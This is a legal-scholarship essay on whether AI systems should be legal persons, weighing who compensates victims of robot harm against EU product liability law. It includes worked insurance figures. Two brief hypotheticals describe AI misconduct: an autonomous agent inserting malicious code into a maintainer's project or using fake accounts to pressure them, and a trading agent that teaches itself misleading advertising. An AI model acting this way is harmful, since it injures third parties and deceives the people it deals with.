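The remark does not answer the objections, because a person with a hidden motive can still be right that a robot has no directors. Nor can opponents clear themselves by denying a motive they are supposedly unaware of. The accompanying advice to avoid the word "person" is more useful. It would weaken the human-rights objection, since talk of robot persons invites comparison with natural persons, but it would not help with the objections about companies and trusts, because someone still has to pay when the program does damage,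 whatever the legislature calls the new status.

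## Who pays for the harm: Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, and Wojtczak's replies

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published a case against electronic persons that centres on unpaid damages. Much like Wojtczak, they see legal personality as a fiction that lawmakers adopt when it is useful, and one that divides into separate rights and obligations, so an entity can be more or less of a legal person. Księżak and Wojtczak quote with approval their remark that legal personhood is "not an all-or-nothing proposition" and their advice that a legislature creating the status should specify the rights and duties that go with it.

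Both sides therefore accept that a parliament could make a robot a legal person, but they disagree about whether people the robot injured would actually receive compensation.

### The case against a new kind of debtor

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant judge any new legal person by what they take to be the basic purposes of a human legal system. The law should further the material interests of the persons it recognises and enforce sufficiently weighty moral rights and obligations. If equally weighty moral rights conflict, it should give priority to those of human beings. They admit that this last rule is speciesism, but consider it a mild form.

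Bryson, Diamantis and Grant find no moral need for robot personality. Scholars disagree about what gives a being moral rights, but the robots of 2017 had none on any plausible test, and no one has to build a robot that would pass. Legislators could ban human-like AI, as they might ban human cloning, or confine it to small-scale individual work that never becomes a commercial product. Even a robot with moral rights would not automatically qualify for legal personality, because lawmakers would first have to check whether its legal rights would conflict with those of existing persons. This argument has little force against Wojtczak, who does not base legal status on moral rights.

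The practical part of the argument does apply to Wojtczak. Bryson and her colleagues point out that a legal right or duty may have no effect in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used that rule to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed, which nature could not have done for itself. Duties also need a way to be enforced. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the United Nations could bring claims against states, but it took another half century to confirm that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches. There is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

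The abuse they fear most is the liability shield, in which people use an artificial person to avoid paying for harm they caused. Their main example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council ran up debts in its own name. When the price of tin collapsed, it became insolvent, and its creditors turned to the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the states did not have to pay. The creditors had made their contracts with the Council, and no rule of English or international law made its members liable for its debts, so the creditors could only hope that the states would pay voluntarily.

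A court can sometimes avoid this result by veil piercing, which means looking past an artificial person and holding the people behind it liable, but it needs a legal basis to do so. In 1926 an arbitral tribunal was able to look behind a legal form to help individual members of the Cayuga people because the treaty that gave it jurisdiction required it to apply principles of equity. The House of Lords was under no such requirement. Even where the law allows veil piercing, courts use it sparingly, and the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared it to lightning.

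The Tin Council case shows the risk of careless drafting, but it does not show that every artificial debtor will be unable to pay. The states had left open who would pay if the money ran out, and a statute on AI could specify this in one sentence. In another respect, the danger is greater with AI, because the Council's creditors had chosen to do business with it and could have asked for guarantees, whereas a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot never chose to deal with it.

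### When nobody directs the machine

Veil piercing also assumes that there is someone behind the robot whom a court can hold liable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect that some advanced robots will have no human directing them once they are in operation, so a court might find no one. It is also unclear who would represent the robot in court. The law could require its creators to fund an account for it, but the account could run out, and then the robot could not compensate anyone. Courts have other ways to hold an insolvent human to account, from an apology to prison, but none of them works on a robot.

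Księżak and Wojtczak give a relevant example, although they direct it at people who think that only human fault can make a company culpable. A company's three directors vote on whether to strengthen a building. One votes for it, one votes against it, and one abstains, so the motion fails and the building collapses. A court finds the company at fault, although the decision does not match the will of the board as a whole. They conclude that culpability can belong to a system of people and rules, and perhaps to an AI system too. The example may show that an AI system could be at fault, but the victims of the collapse need a debtor with money, and the company has money only if somebody gave it capital or insured it.

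The absence of a directing human is also less of an obstacle to liability than Bryson and her colleagues suggest, because the law can base liability on ownership, profit or a duty of maintenance as easily as on control. For example, it can make a dam's owner liable for a flood even if nobody was operating the dam at the time. The hard case is a machine with no owner, and Księżak and Wojtczak foresee special guarantee funds for such "ownerless robots".

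Bryson, Diamantis and Grant end by demanding that synthetic entities never become persons "either in law or fact". This goes further than their argument supports. They say that a full treatment would examine each right and obligation in turn, but they do not attempt one. Their points about robots with empty accounts apply when a robot owes damages, but not to a bare right of authorship, such as Księżak and Wojtczak would give to creative AI, because that right leaves nobody unpaid.

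### The replies to Hildebrandt

When Wojtczak discusses liability, she answers a 2019 warning by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. It is similar to the warning in the 2017 article, which Wojtczak does not cite there. Hildebrandt wrote that legal personhood should not allow those who develop and employ artificial agents to "outsource and escape responsibility", since they would then take risks at other people's expense. Wojtczak thinks lawmakers can note the warning and then disregard it.

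Her first remedy is financial autonomy. The AI would have its own assets, as a limited liability partnership does, supplied by those who profit from its activity. She also suggests compulsory insurance, priced according to the AI's failure rate. Victims would then have one debtor, the AI, and would not have to work out how to divide the blame among the producer, user, trainer and data provider. Alternatively, lawmakers could make whoever has to maintain the AI liable for its failures. She adds that AI is supposed to make fewer mistakes than people, so there should be less damage to pay for. Finally, she wants lawmakers to leave any unsafe element out of the bundle.

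These replies vary a good deal in strength. The partnership is an awkward model because its purpose is to protect the partners from debts that the firm cannot pay, which is what worries Hildebrandt and Bryson. Liability for whoever maintains the AI is a better answer. It applies even if no one directs the machine, and it gives the victim a debtor whom a badly drafted founding document can't leave without funds. But it also brings back the human debtor, which makes the AI's own liability less necessary. As for the bundle, Wojtczak would have to say whether a duty to pay damages is one of the safe elements, since Bryson and her colleagues think it is the dangerous one.

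The book's chapter on liability does not cite the 2017 article. Its closest reply is a comment on the European Parliament's 2020 proposal, which combined compulsory insurance for high-risk systems with a compensation fund for exceptional cases. Księżak and Wojtczak write that such measures "may allay the fears" of people who think victims would have no redress if an AI itself were liable. The remark is fair, although Parliament designed the measures for AI without legal personality.

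They want the AI itself to be liable, at least in certain cases, mainly out of fairness to operators. They think it would seem unjust to make an operator pay for harm in which the operator played a negligible part. They also ask why a hospital should face stricter liability for using a surgical robot than for using a human surgeon, if the robot is more precise. Under fault-based rules, they would excuse a user who chose a properly certified system and followed the manufacturer's instructions. That rule is defensible, but it creates part of the gap in liability that making the AI liable is supposed to fill.

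### An example with two victims

In an invented example, a delivery robot is a legal person with a fund of €200,000. It causes a crash, and two people have valid claims against it, one for €150,000 and one for €250,000.

| Who can pay | First victim receives | Second victim receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund alone, shared in proportion | €75,000 | €125,000 | €200,000 |
| The fund alone, with the first victim paid first | €150,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 |
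| The fund and an insurer that covers up to €100,000 | €112,500 | €187,500 | €100,000 |
| The fund and an insurer that covers €200,000 or more | €150,000 | €250,000 | None |
| A solvent manufacturer with unlimited liability | €150,000 | €250,000 | None |

If the fund is the only source of compensation, the victims lose half of what the robot owes them, and one of them could be left with a fifth if those who sue first are paid first. Insurance covers the shortfall if its limit is high enough, and so does a liable manufacturer if it is still in business.

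None of these figures depends on the robot being a legal person. If the owner were liable and held the policy, the insurer would pay the same amounts. Car insurance works this way, and EU law already requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. A similar body would cover robots whose owners can't be traced. Legal personality would let victims sue the robot by name, which might save them some trouble, but they would still have to prove that it caused the harm. Księżak and Wojtczak think causation is so hard to prove with opaque systems that they suggest having a jury of sworn experts decide it.

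### What a single debtor does to the maker

The same example illustrates the European Economic and Social Committee's moral hazard objection. Suppose the manufacturer supplied the €200,000, and the crash has a one in ten chance of happening unless the manufacturer runs a €30,000 safety test that removes the danger. Without the test, the expected harm is a tenth of €400,000, or €40,000, so the test is worth running. A manufacturer liable for all the damage would run it, but one that could lose only the fund would have an expected loss of €20,000 and would save €10,000 by skipping the test. If the buyer supplied the fund, the manufacturer would risk only its reputation.

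Wojtczak's insurance premium could correct this. If the test cut the premium by €40,000, buyers would pay more for a tested robot, and the manufacturer would have a reason to run the test. But the insurer has to know the failure rate. A new model has no record, and an update can change the behaviour of every robot in a fleet overnight, so early premiums would be partly guesswork. An insurer that paid the victims could also try to recover the money from a careless manufacturer, but only if the law kept the manufacturer liable. The single debtor is therefore safest for the public when the manufacturer also remains liable.

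### Whether AI causes fewer accidents

Wojtczak wrote in 2021 that the claim of AI being less fallible than people "checks out for now". Księżak and Wojtczak give the example of medical diagnosis, including the diagnosis of breast cancer. They also expect autonomous cars to displace human drivers because the cars are safer.

Good recent evidence supports part of this. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the trial tested doctors working with AI, it supports using AI as a tool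 better than it supports letting AI work alone.

Autonomous agents can also do damage that accuracy figures don't measure. An agent with internet access might, for example, slip malicious code into a stranger's software project, or create fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintains it. An insurer could not judge this risk from a low error rate in reading X-rays. But if the maintainer could trace the agent to the organisation running it, a court could make that organisation pay, and there would be no need to make the agent itself a debtor.

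Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that designers may build robots to respect other people's rights, but reply that some accidents will happen anyway. Even a large fall in accidents would not fully answer them, because it would make insurance cheaper without settling who has to buy it.

### What EU law now offers victims

The EU has given many victims the main advantage of a single debtor without creating a new legal person. The 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas it was unclear whether the 1985 directive did. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old one continues to govern earlier products.

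A victim still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link. But a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the whole amount. In the example, if the robot was defective, the two victims could demand the full €400,000 from one liable company and leave it to recover the others' shares. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against the importer. The directive does not cap compensation.

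The directive also deals with the worry about learning machines that led Parliament to consider electronic persons in 2017. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer is exempt if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but member states may exclude this defence.

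The directive still leaves gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. A firm that loses money on a trading program's bad deal gets nothing under it, and neither does someone harmed by a system that wasn't defective. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims by giving similar rights to evidence and similar presumptions to people who sue over someone's fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims depend mainly on national law. Księżak and Wojtczak had been unimpressed by the drafts of both directives, fearing that the many conditions and exceptions would make court cases longer and more complicated.

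An electronic debtor would add most in these gaps. But strict liability for operators, which Parliament proposed in 2020, could fill them as well.

### Limited liability under another name

The best functional case for partial personality starts from the drawbacks of strict liability. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, considers systems whose harmful conduct nobody could have predicted, such as a used-car trading agent that teaches itself to use misleading advertisements. Liability for negligence works badly here because the developers and users may have done everything the standard of care required. Strict liability would compensate the victim, but it might discourage production if manufacturers were liable and discourage purchases if users were. Novelli suggests that a separate legal person with its own assets could secure victims'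 claims and preserve the incentive to innovate.

But someone has to supply the assets. If manufacturers or users must supply enough to cover every likely claim, they pay roughly what they would under strict liability. Letting them supply less saves them money by leaving some victims unpaid. For the people behind the AI, personality mostly adds a limit on their losses, and whether they deserve one is a question of industrial policy. Legislators gave companies such a limit to encourage investment, and they might reasonably want to do the same for some kinds of AI.

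Pałka (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Dyskusje na temat przyznania sztucznej inteligencji podmiotowości prawnej* ("Discussions on granting legal personality to ..."), an article in a Polish private law journal. She thinks only partial personality is worth considering, and that even its content would be hard to define. She examines the claims that it would close liability gaps, give legal effect to declarations an AI makes on a person's behalf, and let AI hold copyright. In her view, these aims are either not worth pursuing or achievable by simpler, more direct and proven means.

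Pałka has the stronger argument on compensation. A legislature that wants to limit AI companies' liability can do so by statute and decide openly how much of the risk victims or taxpayers should carry. Many countries already cap nuclear operators' liability this way without making reactors legal persons.
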